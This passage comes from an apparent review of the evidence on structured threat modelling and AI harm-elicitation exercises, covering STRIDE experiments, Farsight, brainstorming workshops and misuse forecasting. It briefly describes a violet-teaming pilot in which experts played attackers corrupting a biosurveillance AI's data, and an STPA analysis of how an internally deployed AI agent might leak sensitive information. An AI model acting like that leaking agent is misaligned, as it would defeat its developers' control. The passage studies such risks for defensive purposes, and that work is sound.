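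Of these student studies, this before-and-after comparison comes closest to showing what developers miss on their own. But the teams spent an average of 74 hours on the STRIDE analysis, and no other team spent the same time in open discussion, so extra time with the system could explain much of the improvement.

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) ran a controlled experiment on two variants of STRIDE. In the "per element" variant, the team considers each part of the system diagram separately, and in the "per interaction" variant it considers pairs of parts that communicate. The 110 participants, all master's students, analyzed a home monitoring system in 27 teams. The per-element teams had higher recall, 0.62 against 0.49 (p = 0.028), but precision and speed did not differ significantly. The experiment compared the variants only with each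 other, so it doesn't show whether either is better than no method.

Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison with 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022). This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better, but again neither precision nor speed differed significantly. They did not measure recall, the only overall measure on which the variants had differed in the original experiment.

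| Study | Teams | Valid threats per person-hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 | About 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 | About 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 | About 1.3 | 0.40 | – |
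| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 | About 1.8 | 0.43 | – |

The published speeds are harder to compare, because the first study counted person-hours and the other two timed whole teams. Tuma and Scandariato's 4.35 valid threats an hour is the output of about four students, while the first study's 1.8 is per person. The table therefore divides the team rates by team size.

The recall figures are even less comparable. Teams in the 2018 experiment found an average of 14 or 12 valid threats, compared with 21 in the earlier study, but their recall was higher because the reference list had only about 23 threats instead of about 60. Precision also depended on the marking rules. In the replication, a threat without a clear description counted as invalid even if it was real, which probably explains why 63 of one pair's 70 entries were invalid. In all three studies, researchers judged the threats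 on paper and nobody tried to carry them out.

### Do some methods find more than others?

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but the experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* found the same advantage among practitioners at their workplaces, so it is not limited to students. It also found that misuse cases tended to draw attention to threats from earlier stages of development. Both studies compared each method only with the other.

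The longer lists may partly reflect the format, because a tree may encourage people to split one threat into several branches. An advantage found in one experiment can also fail to replicate. Mbaka and Tuma describe an experiment in which a diagram-based method identified threats more effectively than a text-based one. When the same research group repeated the experiment, the two methods identified threats of equivalent quality.

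In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues observed 15 practitioners in four teams at two automotive organisations. At each organisation, one team applied STRIDE to each element of a system diagram. The other used eSTRIDE, in which they first identified the assets worth protecting and then followed scenarios through the diagram. The two methods produced the same number of threats in a given time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. With only two teams per method, the difference could easily reflect who was on them. Still, the result suggests that a team short of time should start with what it most wants to protect, as STPA does.

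### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

The best evidence that threat modelling leads to action comes from the organisation that defends New York City's government from cyber attacks. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues trained 25 of its 67 staff in threat modelling, as they report in *The Battle for New York*. The trainees averaged nearly 15 years' experience in information technology and security, but none had applied a threat-modelling method before. The study had no control group.

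The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. After an hour's class, each participant applied it to their own job in a session with a researcher, which took 37 minutes on average. They identified the asset their work most depended on, what it needed to function, what could disrupt those needs and who or what could take advantage. They then wrote a defence plan.

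The 25 plans contained 147 protective measures. Participants said that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing measures and 36% were already sufficiently in place. The paper's introduction describes 64% as "new and unimplemented", which combines the first two groups. Twelve participants said they now understood something they had never considered, but 13 said they had discovered nothing new. Two senior leaders judged all but one of the plans at least somewhat likely to address the threats, but only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately.

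Thirty days later, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their measures, and 20 said they had made the method's ideas part of their routine. After 120 days, the organisation had adopted eight kinds of control. The researchers could measure the effects of three:

- **Stronger logins.** The organisation required a second proof of identity for 80 accounts. This blocked attempts from abroad to take over five accounts with special privileges.
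- **More sensors.** Staff installed 1,331 sensors on computers that they had not been monitoring. These identified 541 intrusion attempts, of which 59 were critical.
- **Outside testers.** In a 24-hour trial, 17 security researchers looked for flaws in a public web service. They found three unknown vulnerabilities, which staff then fixed.

The defences changed, and the blocked logins are some evidence of less harm, so the study measured outcomes much closer to real harm than the student experiments did. It's less clear that the method caused these improvements. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the recommendations were straightforward, and experienced staff would already have known about two-step logins. The training gave staff time to think and a reason to raise the matter with their leaders, who were supporting the study. An hour spent listing what to fix first might have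 had a similar effect.

The outside testers also found the three vulnerabilities, although a participant had suggested inviting them. Nobody knows how many of the 541 intrusion attempts would have done damage without the sensors, though the engineer in charge thought all of them could have.

The login records illustrate why the frequency of a problem is a poor guide to whether it is malicious. Of 3,749 failed logins in the 120 days, the organisation attributed 3,731 to staff who had forgotten their passwords. The attacks were among the other 18, so a team that ranked problems by frequency would have put forgotten passwords ahead of the attacks.

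The main difficulty for a small product team is that these participants were defending a network they knew well against outsiders. The charity's staff would instead have to predict how the people they serve, or people posing as them, might use the assistant against someone else.

### Sorting real threats from false ones

Most research on threat modelling counts the threats that teams list, but teams also have to decide which of those threats are real. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, 2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed actual threats with fabricated ones. When students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, adding a data flow diagram did not significantly help them tell real threats from fabricated ones, though they thought it was useful.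 The data flow diagram might still help teams think of threats, which this experiment did not test.

Language models can now draft threat lists, which makes it more important to sort valid threats from invalid ones. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) propose an experiment to test whether advice from a model helps practitioners check threats. They piloted the design with 41 master's students.

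Two studies tested lists of threats written by models. In *Auspex* (2025), six of eight experts said a threat-modelling assistant's scenarios were realistic for their systems. This is encouraging for precision but doesn't measure what the assistant missed. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with lists by novices and experts. The tools did particularly badly on the threats experts had identified.

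The second study used software to measure how closely the tools' threats resembled those of the human analysts, so it was not designed to credit a tool for finding a real threat that all the analysts had missed. Language models have also improved greatly since both studies, so neither reliably indicates what a team could get from a current model.

### The violet teaming pilot

The most recent exercise asked people to think as attackers about a specific AI tool. Violet teaming combines red teaming with the design of defences, and also considers the institutions that would use a technology. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, describe a pilot workshop on AI for biosurveillance, the monitoring of people and the environment for signs of disease. Experts worked in groups of four or five that mixed biology, AI, security and policy. Each group followed one imagined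 tool through three sessions of about an hour:

1. As government advisers, they proposed the AI capability that would help most.
2. As a well-resourced group planning to cause harm, they decided whether the capability was worth acquiring.
3. As government officials, they planned how to introduce the tool and deal with the misuse they had identified.

Public debate about AI in biology often concerns its use in designing dangerous pathogens. In the second session, the groups concluded that their specified tools were not particularly useful for this and would complicate such a plan when simpler alternatives exist. They raised other kinds of misuse, in which someone might corrupt the tool's data or break into it to create false alarms, which could distract from a real attack or destroy confidence in the system.

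The attacker's task probably helped, because deciding whether to acquire the tool made the groups compare it with what an attacker could do without it. A group that only asks whether someone could misuse a tool can almost always answer yes. The researchers also thought people discussed weaknesses more candidly because they knew they would get a chance to fix them. One group's fix was to phone the laboratory to confirm any alarming result, which would work even if an intruder had altered the display.

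In the pilot, experts playing attackers took about an hour to identify misuse quite different from the usual fears. There was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show that the role caused this difference. It could also be because the groups discussed particular biological AI tools, while the usual fears concern the whole class. The same experts might have reached the same conclusions if someone had just described the tool and asked what could go wrong.

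The pilot also does not show that the dismissed misuse is unlikely, since small groups judged it so within an invented scenario. Batalis and colleagues organised and moderated the workshop, and they say it was meant to produce a wide range of ideas rather than to measure risk. They do not report how many misuse paths the groups listed, and they did not have outside judges rate them. The tools were hypothetical, so nobody could try the steps or compare the groups' ideas with misuse after release.

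## What happened when structured exercises were tried on AI products?

In trials of structured exercises on AI products, people often listed more possible harms, but nobody showed that the extra harms were real. The trials below counted items or asked people to rate them, so they reach only the two lowest levels of the ladder of outcomes. None of the researchers tested the listed misuse on a working product or followed a product after its release.

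Without an exercise, many developers don't think about harm at all. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first interviewed ten Google employees who build AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions given to a language model. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it did. One engineer admitted to using compliance tools such as checklists only when required.

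### Farsight and a written guide

Farsight is software that appears beside the window where a developer writes a prompt. When the developer runs the prompt, an alert symbol shows how many news reports about past AI failures resemble the prompt. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the most similar reports and a list of ways people might use the application, each with one possible harm. Google's language model PaLM 2 writes this list and sorts it into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse.

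In the full version, the developer can also open a tree that branches from the application to its uses, then to the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit, delete or add branches. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has only the symbol and the sidebar.

Wang and colleagues tested the software with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They assigned 14 people to each version and 14 to a written guide, at random except that some people had less time available. The guide combined a list of 20 categories of harm with a four-step procedure from Microsoft, in which developers define a product's purpose, describe its uses, consider who is involved and assess how it could harm them. Each participant then did three tasks:

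1. They spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an AI tool that shortens emails, without help.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes listing harms from a tool that detects toxic text, using the software or the guide.
3. They spent up to ten minutes listing harms from a tool that summarises articles, again without help.

Between the first task and the third, the unaided lists grew by an average of 2.42 harms in the Farsight group and 3.00 in the Lite group. In the group with the written guide, they shrank by 0.14. The paper says that the full version was more effective than Lite "across all measures", but Lite did slightly better on this one, so the tree doesn't seem to have been necessary for the gain.

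The written guide was also a structured exercise, with fixed steps and prompts, and it is the closest of the three to the older methods. The trial therefore compared kinds of structure, and no group spent the 25 minutes in open discussion or listing more harms unaided. Repeated practice probably doesn't explain the gains, because the guide group had the same practice and did not improve.

Tiredness might explain part of the difference. Three people in the guide group listed noticeably fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the guide had tired them. The researchers also tested whether each group's change differed from zero, but not whether the groups differed from one another. A direct test might well have confirmed a gap this large, but with 14 people in a group, three tired participants can shift the average considerably.

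### Were the extra harms any good?

Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the quality of the 989 harms from all the tasks. Four of them co-wrote the paper, but none knew which tool a participant had used. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity. The average scores did not change significantly in any group, so participants seem to have listed more harms of about the same quality.

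However, the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had written that a wrong summary might harm a journalist's reputation. On a four-point scale, the three raters gave this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

Averaging three such ratings helps only a little. By a standard formula, about a third of the variation in average likelihood scores, and less than a quarter in average severity scores, would reflect something the raters agreed on. The quality of the lists could therefore have risen or fallen without the researchers noticing, so Farsight's effect is clear only on the lowest level of the ladder.

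Twenty-eight of the participants used both the guide and one version of the software, applying each to a different product, and submitted about four more harms with the software than with the guide. But the language model had written many of those harms. Participants had to choose the ones they agreed with and would report to colleagues. This is a reasonable filter, but it relies on the judgement of people who mostly had little experience of assessing harm.

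### The shift towards misuse

Farsight also changed how people looked for harms. Wang and colleagues analysed what participants said while making their unaided lists. At first, most started from ways the AI could fail, such as a wrong summary or a data leak, an approach the researchers compare to FMEA. After using the software or the guide, people in all three groups thought more about who would use the product and for what. Both versions of the software did more than the guide to make people consider misuse by scammers, hackers and others.

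However, the researchers counted how many people thought about misuse, not how many workable misuse paths they found. Farsight's sidebar also has a misuse tab, and some participants said they had adopted its categories, so the effect may have come simply from reminding people to consider misuse. A sheet of paper with the question "Who might use this to hurt someone?" could have had a similar effect.

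The model's own suggestions varied in quality. Those for a tool that answers maths questions sometimes included scammers using the tool to explain complex investment schemes to victims. Some participants found this relevant and others thought it unrealistic. Nobody checked whether the tool would help a scammer more than an ordinary search engine, so it is unclear which group was right.

Several participants proposed safeguards. Two said that people should be able to appeal if the toxicity detector removed their posts, and one would have reconsidered whether to keep building the product. The study ended before anyone could act on these ideas, so it doesn't show whether the exercise would have changed any designs. Some participants also found the experience discouraging. One said that learning about misuse they could do little to prevent made them anxious. Another worried that people have a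 limited "empathy quota", which warnings without solutions could use up.

### Structured methods against a blank canvas

The most direct comparison with ordinary brainstorming is Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. The researchers held ten workshops, with 54 people in total, on two invented products. One was a chatbot companion called Salieri, and the other was an AI system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Each workshop lasted an hour and 45 minutes, and the teams used one of these methods:

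- **Futures Wheel:** The team assumes that the product has become common and asks what happens next. It then asks the same question about each answer, until it has three rings of consequences.
- **Empathy Mapping:** The team chooses two people the product affects, one whom they find easy to relate to and one whom they don't. It writes down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel.
- **Free-form brainstorming:** The team writes ideas on a blank canvas.

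All the teams then sorted their ideas into benefits and risks and proposed ways to reduce the risks. Half of the teams could also consult a language model. Govers and colleagues reported "a clear advantage for structured methods" on the chatbot, so they left free-form brainstorming out of the kidney workshops.

The figures behind this claim are in an appendix. Five raters scored each item. They came from a pool of 90 people, recruited online, who worked in law or AI engineering. The table gives their average scores for the chatbot's risks. For the Futures Wheel, it shows the average across the three rings, weighted by the number of risks in each.

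| Method | Risks listed | Plausibility (1–5) | Probability (1–7) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 4.63 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Futures Wheel | 111 | 3.53 | 4.45 | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 4.98 | 3.61 | 1.90 |

Both structured methods produced more risks than the blank canvas, but only Empathy Mapping produced better-rated ones. The Futures Wheel's risks were less plausible and less probable than those from the blank canvas, and about as novel. Their plausibility ratings also fell with each ring, from 3.69 to 3.55 to 3.32. This decline is natural when a method asks people to imagine the consequences of consequences, but it means much of the longer list was guesswork about a distant future.

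### One team per combination

Even Empathy Mapping's advantage may have little to do with the method, because only one team tried each combination of product, method and language model use. The chatbot workshops used three methods and the kidney system workshops used two, each with and without the language model, which makes ten combinations for ten workshops.

Because each combination had only one team, a difference between methods could just as well be due to the people on the teams. Teams using the same method can differ widely, as the two hospital teams that used FMEA did.

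The teams in the chatbot workshops differed in AI expertise. Eight of the nine people who used Empathy Mapping, the best-rated method, described themselves as AI experts, compared with four of the 11 who brainstormed freely and four of the nine who used the Futures Wheel. The experts who used Empathy Mapping might have written equally plausible risks if they had brainstormed freely.

The kidney workshops give another reason for doubt. Risks identified by the Futures Wheel teams averaged about 3.85 for severity, compared with 3.30 for the Empathy Mapping teams, whereas Empathy Mapping had scored higher for the chatbot. Each method may suit a different kind of product, but differences between the teams could also explain the change, and this design cannot distinguish the two explanations.

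Many of the differences the paper reports have p-values below 0.001, which would normally rule out chance. But the analysis, as the paper describes it, treats each rating as a separate observation, even though one team wrote dozens of the items. This is like comparing two teaching methods by trying each on one class and counting every exam answer as a separate test of the method. The small p-values show that the lists differed, but not what caused the difference.

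Adding three earlier workshops would still leave too few teams to tell the methods apart. The method comparison covers 256 chatbot risks, while the comparison of teams with and without the language model covers only 176. The other 80 probably come from the earlier workshops, in which teams tried a preliminary version of the AI tool. That would make three teams per method. Even if all three Empathy Mapping teams had beaten all three free-form teams, chance alone would produce a split that complete, in either direction, one time in ten.

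Empathy Mapping could plausibly help teams find misuse, but only if they map someone who would misuse the product. The charity's staff would naturally choose a worried tenant and perhaps a landlord. They would find the man looking for his former partner if they asked what he sees, thinks and does when he opens the assistant. In these workshops, teams chose from stakeholder templates or wrote their own, and nobody required them to include an attacker.

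### Adding a language model to the team

Govers and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI helps a team. Their tool, based on GPT-4.1, could suggest risks, give short hints, group similar ideas and find related incidents. It responded only when the team asked, because people in earlier workshops had found an automatic version intrusive and even "patronising".

The chatbot teams with the tool produced 48% more ideas than those without it, counting benefits, risks and proposed safeguards together, but about half of the extra ideas were benefits. They listed only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). For the kidney system, the teams with the tool listed 10% more risks (46 compared with 42), but they also had more members (14 compared with 11). The paper reports that AI increased the number of ideas for the kidney system by 22%, but that figure matches only the increase in benefits. The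 increase across all three kinds of idea was 41%, mostly because the teams with the tool proposed twice as many safeguards.

Raters gave the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks higher scores for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56), probability and severity. This would be a second-level result on the ladder, but it too comes from comparing three teams with three others. The kidney risks showed no significant difference on any of these measures, though raters considered them more specific to the product. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when the team knows the subject well enough to build on the AI's suggestions. That is plausible, because a team without a transplant specialist can't easily tell good suggestions from bad ones.

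Less than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the model. Teams generally wanted to think of their own ideas first and turned to the model when they were stuck or running out of time. One participant noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure, so teams that leave the model until the end may check its suggestions less carefully.

The tool's effect on confidence is more worrying. After the chatbot workshops, people in the AI-assisted teams reported less anxiety and more confidence in their ability to assess risks. They were also more comfortable with using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97). Yet they had just listed more risks, which raters considered more severe, and the chatbot had not changed. Salieri had no engineers, but one person was reassured that "engineers and developers are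 trying hard to mitigate potential risks".

The reassurance might be justified if the teams' proposed safeguards would work, and raters did consider them somewhat more effective. But nobody built any of them, so this looks much like the false assurance that Rae and Alexander warn about. Premortems, by contrast, lowered confidence in a plan until people wrote solutions. A team that goes straight from risks to safeguards in one session may end it feeling better about a product that is no safer.

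### Giving teams a list to start from

A language model can also list risks before the team meets. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had a model play many people affected by a chatbot companion. Their program starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. In each role, the model names other people who affect the product or are affected by it, and the program repeats this with the new roles. The program then links the roles into a network, and the model lists risks in each role after reading the risks from linked roles.

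The program can rank the risks by how well their authors connect otherwise separate groups. A parent, for example, connects a child's home life with schools and technology. With this ranking, the list scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.32 for a list from a single prompt. But the researchers scored only risks that matched something human participants had written in earlier workshops. Risks that the model found but every participant missed were excluded, so the score does not measure novelty in the usual sense.

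The risk that a child could come to rely too much on the chatbot scored 5 out of 5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had documented this harm.

The more useful experiment involved 40 young people, most from non-Western backgrounds, who regularly used chatbots. They worked in 11 teams of three or four. Five teams received a list of risks written by AI practitioners, and six received one from the program. All the teams then used the Futures Wheel to look for more risks.

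| Average per team | Practitioners' list | Model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate risks | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the model's list found more risks, and all of the gain came from the outer rings. This study had several teams in each group, unlike Govers and colleagues' study, so one unusual team could not determine the result. The paper calls the difference significant but gives neither a statistical test nor the spread between teams. Nobody rated these risks for quality, so the result is on the lowest level of the ladder. Raters in the earlier chatbot workshops had also found the least plausible risks in the outer rings.

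Every team used the same method, so the comparison tests only the effect of the starting list, not whether structure helps. The lists also differed in how specific they were, as well as in who wrote them. The model's items were usually concrete, such as "The chatbot might miss signs that a user is in danger or crisis," while many of the practitioners' items were vague, such as "Difficulties in legislating effectively." It is much easier to ask "what happens next?" about a concrete event, so rewriting the practitioners' items as specific events might have produced the same gain.

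The lists may also have differed in length. The paper says they had the same number of risks and prints 20 items from each, but the model's list has ellipses where more items may have been. If that list was longer, the teams that used it had more to build on.

For misuse, the content of the starting list matters more than its length. The practitioners' list mentions hackers and scams, while none of the model's 20 printed items involves an attacker. Privacy and security was the only category in which teams with the practitioners' list found more risks, averaging 1.5 against 1.0. This difference is too small to rely on, and the 1.5 is odd because five teams can't average 1.5 whole risks. Still, a team that starts from a list of accidents and side effects has little reason to think about attackers. A charity that asked a model for "risks" could receive 20 sensible items, none of them about misuse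 by a violent former partner.

### Can a model replace the team?

A fair test would give the same product to a language model, a team and a team with a model, and then try out every item they listed. None of these studies did that. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared the risks that people and models listed. The human participants listed 244 risks for the chatbot. The combined output of all the researchers' programs matched 108 of these (44%), so the models missed more than half.

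Many of the risks the people identified may not have been real, so that percentage is not the models' recall. The paper also doesn't report how many of the models' risks the people missed, so the overlap doesn't show whether the people or the models found more risks.

The human list may not have come entirely from people either. Zhou and colleagues took it from eight of the chatbot workshops that Govers and colleagues describe, and present it as the result of brainstorming from a blank slate. But Govers and colleagues describe only five chatbot workshops without an AI tool, so at least three of the eight must have had one, unless the published descriptions leave some workshops out. If the list does include AI suggestions, some of the matches could be between the outputs of two language models.

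The studies' findings also differ on which risks models are good at identifying. Govers and colleagues noticed that people's risks were more often about society and the long term, while the model's were mostly about what the AI could do wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model's list led teams to more social and long-term risks than the practitioners' list did. The instructions probably explain the difference. Govers and colleagues asked for one specific risk in under ten words, whereas Zhou and colleagues had the model speak as parents, clinicians and policymakers. A model's list depends heavily on the instructions it is given, much as a team's list depends on the form it uses.

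The result also depends on the model, as *Who Analyses the Analyser?* showed by comparing vendors. PaLM 2 and GPT-4.1 are far weaker than current models, so a team today would probably get a longer and better list than these participants did.

A stronger model would still lack some of what a team knows. For example, a description of Klein's military planning project would not have included the slow laptops. Similarly, a model can suggest that an impostor might email a landlord, but the charity's caseworkers may know that a particular landlord sends documents to anyone who asks politely.

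A model's list can also include problems with the director's favourite feature that employees might be afraid to raise. If premortems work mainly by giving people permission to dissent, such a list could have part of the same effect, because nobody in the room would have to raise the subject first. None of the trials tested this. Govers and colleagues recruited strangers and assigned them to teams, so participants had no boss to contradict.

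### Learning from past incidents

A model can also search for relevant failures of other products instead of inventing harms. Farsight did this by comparing the text of a prompt with news reports, but participants rated the feature lower than its other features, partly because many of the reports were irrelevant. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to improve the matching. GPT-4o labels each of the 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products in their system with features such as the type of technology, the industry and the kind of user. The system then recommends the incidents that share the most important features with a new product and have similar descriptions.

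One result suggests how this could help identify misuse. For Selzy, a tool that writes marketing emails, the system recommended an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while a search based on text alone recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge. The phishing case shows a way someone could abuse Selzy, and it would be just as relevant to the charity's email function.

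In the paper's headline result, GPT-4o preferred the system's recommendation to the text search's in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). This doesn't show that the system foresaw any harm. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the comparison largely measured how well the system had learned GPT-4o's preferences. One author checked 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which suggests the preferences were reasonable, but only in the view of one person who knew the project well.

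The figure rose to 91.4% after the researchers added 13 features, such as the vulnerable groups affected and the safeguards present. But they also changed the criteria GPT-4o used to judge the results, and based both changes on the same interviews. The rise therefore doesn't show how much the new features helped.

Tang and colleagues also had 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, use the system. Each made a plan for assessing the risks of a product, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including clarity, completeness and confidence. One participant said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", and the incidents provided reasons that could justify it.

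The study had no control group, and only the participants rated their plans. People who spend an hour or more improving a plan will usually think it is better, whatever tool they use. Like the premortem studies of confidence, this result is not on the ladder of outcomes. It also doesn't show whether lists of past incidents help a team predict new ones, since testing that requires comparing the predictions with later events.

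### FMEA and STPA on AI systems

Engineers have also applied the older methods to AI more or less unchanged. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners about their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could help structure the assessment of social and ethical risks, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the fast pace of AI development. The interviews are evidence about whether people might adopt the methods, but provide little evidence about what people would find by using them.

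Some of the same researchers then used both methods on text-to-image models in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They found failures and hazards not only in the models but also in data preparation, in how several models worked together and in how people used the product. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three kinds of AI, from a simple statistical model to a generative one. They found that its main steps needed only a few adaptations, which they wrote up as a guide called PHASE.

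Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a more advanced system. The analysis started from a published argument that an AI company could use a capable agent internally without the agent leaking sensitive information. Mylius listed the unsafe control actions in that scenario and worked out how some of them could occur. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggests that language models could do more of the analysis because the procedure is systematic.

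These demonstrations show that a skilled analyst can complete an FMEA or STPA of an AI system and identify sensible hazards. None of them had a control, such as a second analyst who spent the same number of hours on the same system without the method, so they can't show that the method found anything the analyst would otherwise have missed. Mylius compared the method's results with an argument that other researchers had written for a different purpose. Any careful reader who spent days on that argument would probably have found gaps in it.

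## Do the misuse paths listed before release match what happens afterwards?

Misuse paths listed before release partly match the misuse that follows, but the evidence is thin. In the best-documented case, OpenAI foresaw that its early language models could be used for political disinformation. It later doubted its first idea of how people would produce that disinformation, and it had not expected some other kinds of misuse to be so common. None of the studies below took a list from a structured hazard exercise, finalized it before release and then counted the misuse it had missed, though each did part of this.

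### A frozen list and a record of incidents

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is an established idea in risk management. An international standard from 2019 stresses it, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). For a hazard exercise, the test would work like this:

1. Before release, the team describes each misuse path in enough detail for a stranger to recognise it, and gives a dated copy to an outsider.
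2. Beside each path, the team notes what it changed in the product, if anything.
3. After release, someone who has not seen the list records incidents for a fixed period, using logs, complaints and interviews.
4. Judges match the incidents to the list, following rules that the team wrote before release.
5. The judges count the paths that appear in both records (hits), the incident paths that nobody listed (misses) and the listed paths without an incident (possible false alarms).

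Suppose the housing charity freezes its list of 18 items, and the incidents of the next six months follow five paths, three of which are on the list. The list then included 60% of the paths that people used. Any of the three that staff had already listed without the exercise would not be evidence that the exercise helped.

The 15 items without an incident are not all false alarms, because the outcome also depends on what the team did about them:

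| | Misuse recorded | No misuse recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, and the team added a safeguard | The safeguard failed | The safeguard worked, or nobody tried |
| Listed, but the team did nothing | The team ignored a warning | A false alarm, or misuse that nobody noticed |
| Not listed | A miss | Unknown |

If people follow a misuse path that the team listed and then ignored, a better exercise would not have helped. The team needed someone with the authority to act on the list.

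Vague wording can inflate the number of hits. An item that reads "someone misuses the email function" would count as a hit for the man looking for his former partner, a tenant who threatens a neighbour and a thief after bank details, but it wouldn't help the charity prevent any of them. "Someone with an old letter poses as a tenant and has the landlord reply to a new address" is easier to prove wrong, and it also points to a safeguard. It makes sense to split an item whenever its versions would need different safeguards.

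Judges could measure this inflation with decoys. They would receive the charity's incidents mixed with incidents from an unrelated product, such as a travel chatbot, with product names removed. If the charity's list matched 40% of the travel incidents, a 60% match with its own incidents would be much less impressive.

Hindsight has a similar effect, because a judge who knows what happened can read it into an ambiguous sentence. It also makes any framework built from past cases look better than it is. *Silent Success* (2026) describes nine cases in which a check wrongly reported success, including a release test that passed for two weeks without checking anything. The paper acknowledges that its framework was fitted to known cases, almost all of them analysed afterwards, and that this gives no grounds for claiming it can predict new ones. Only one of the nine was found by applying the framework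 to something new.

### The hit rates of 23 language models

The closest attempt at this test used a very small AI product. *From Output to Process* (Morozumi and Hayashi, 2025) studied CrossConnect, a system that paired 28 people from cities and regions to exchange ideas. One developer built and ran it from a home office under contract to a television broadcaster. After the project, the researchers gave 23 language models a description of the system and asked each for 25 incident scenarios. They did this three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios. An expert then compared each scenario with the project's incident reports and emails.

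The share of a model's scenarios that matched a real incident, or "hit rate", ranged from 9.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 58.2% for Llama 4 Maverick Turbo. The models presumably had no access to the project's private records, so they could not have copied the answers. This is an advantage over studies in which people explain accidents they already know about.

However, this kind of hit rate is closer to precision than recall. The paper does not report how many incidents there were, so the share that a model predicted is unknown. The best model averaged about 15 hits per list of 25. A one-person project with 28 participants probably didn't have 15 different incidents, so many of those hits must have described the same few. A model could therefore get a high hit rate by describing one bug in 15 ways, even if it missed every other incident.

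The scoring was also generous to vague scenarios. The project's records included a bug that stopped the matching from working properly in one of five rounds, which left some participants with few partners or none. Morozumi and Hayashi credit the top model with pinpointing a core flaw for a scenario in which the algorithm "has a bug, and the matching results are not generated as expected", although nearly all software has a bug at some point. They give the same credit to a scenario in which a bug paired people with very different skills, although the actual bug had a different consequence. They argue that specific scenarios are the sign of a good analysis, but specificity earns no extra credit in their hit rate.

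One expert did all the scoring and knew what had gone wrong. Three months later, the expert rescored 173 of the scenarios and made the same decision about whether each was a hit in 98.8% of cases. The expert was therefore consistent, but another judge might have counted different scenarios as hits.

There is also reason for some caution about the model ranking. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 33.3%, although its name suggests it is closely related to the winner and the researchers assigned both models the same style of reasoning. All 23 models are older than those a team would use today.

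The study offers little evidence about misuse. The incident it describes was an accident, and its rules excluded some attacks. The expert rejected a scenario in which an intruder used the developer's home Wi-Fi to steal participants' personal information, because the weakness was not specific to the AI. That rule suits a study of AI risks, but the theft would harm participants whichever part of the system the intruder used. The study also didn't include a list that the developer had written before release, so it doesn't show whether the models found anything the developer would have missed.

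### Developers' worries and reported harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compares what developers write about their models with harms reported in the news. It covers 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside models on the website Hugging Face. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the template's default text. About 2% of all the cards named actual risks.

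The researchers sorted these risks into seven categories. They did the same with 967 risks from academic frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. The table shows four of the categories.

| Category | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
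| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
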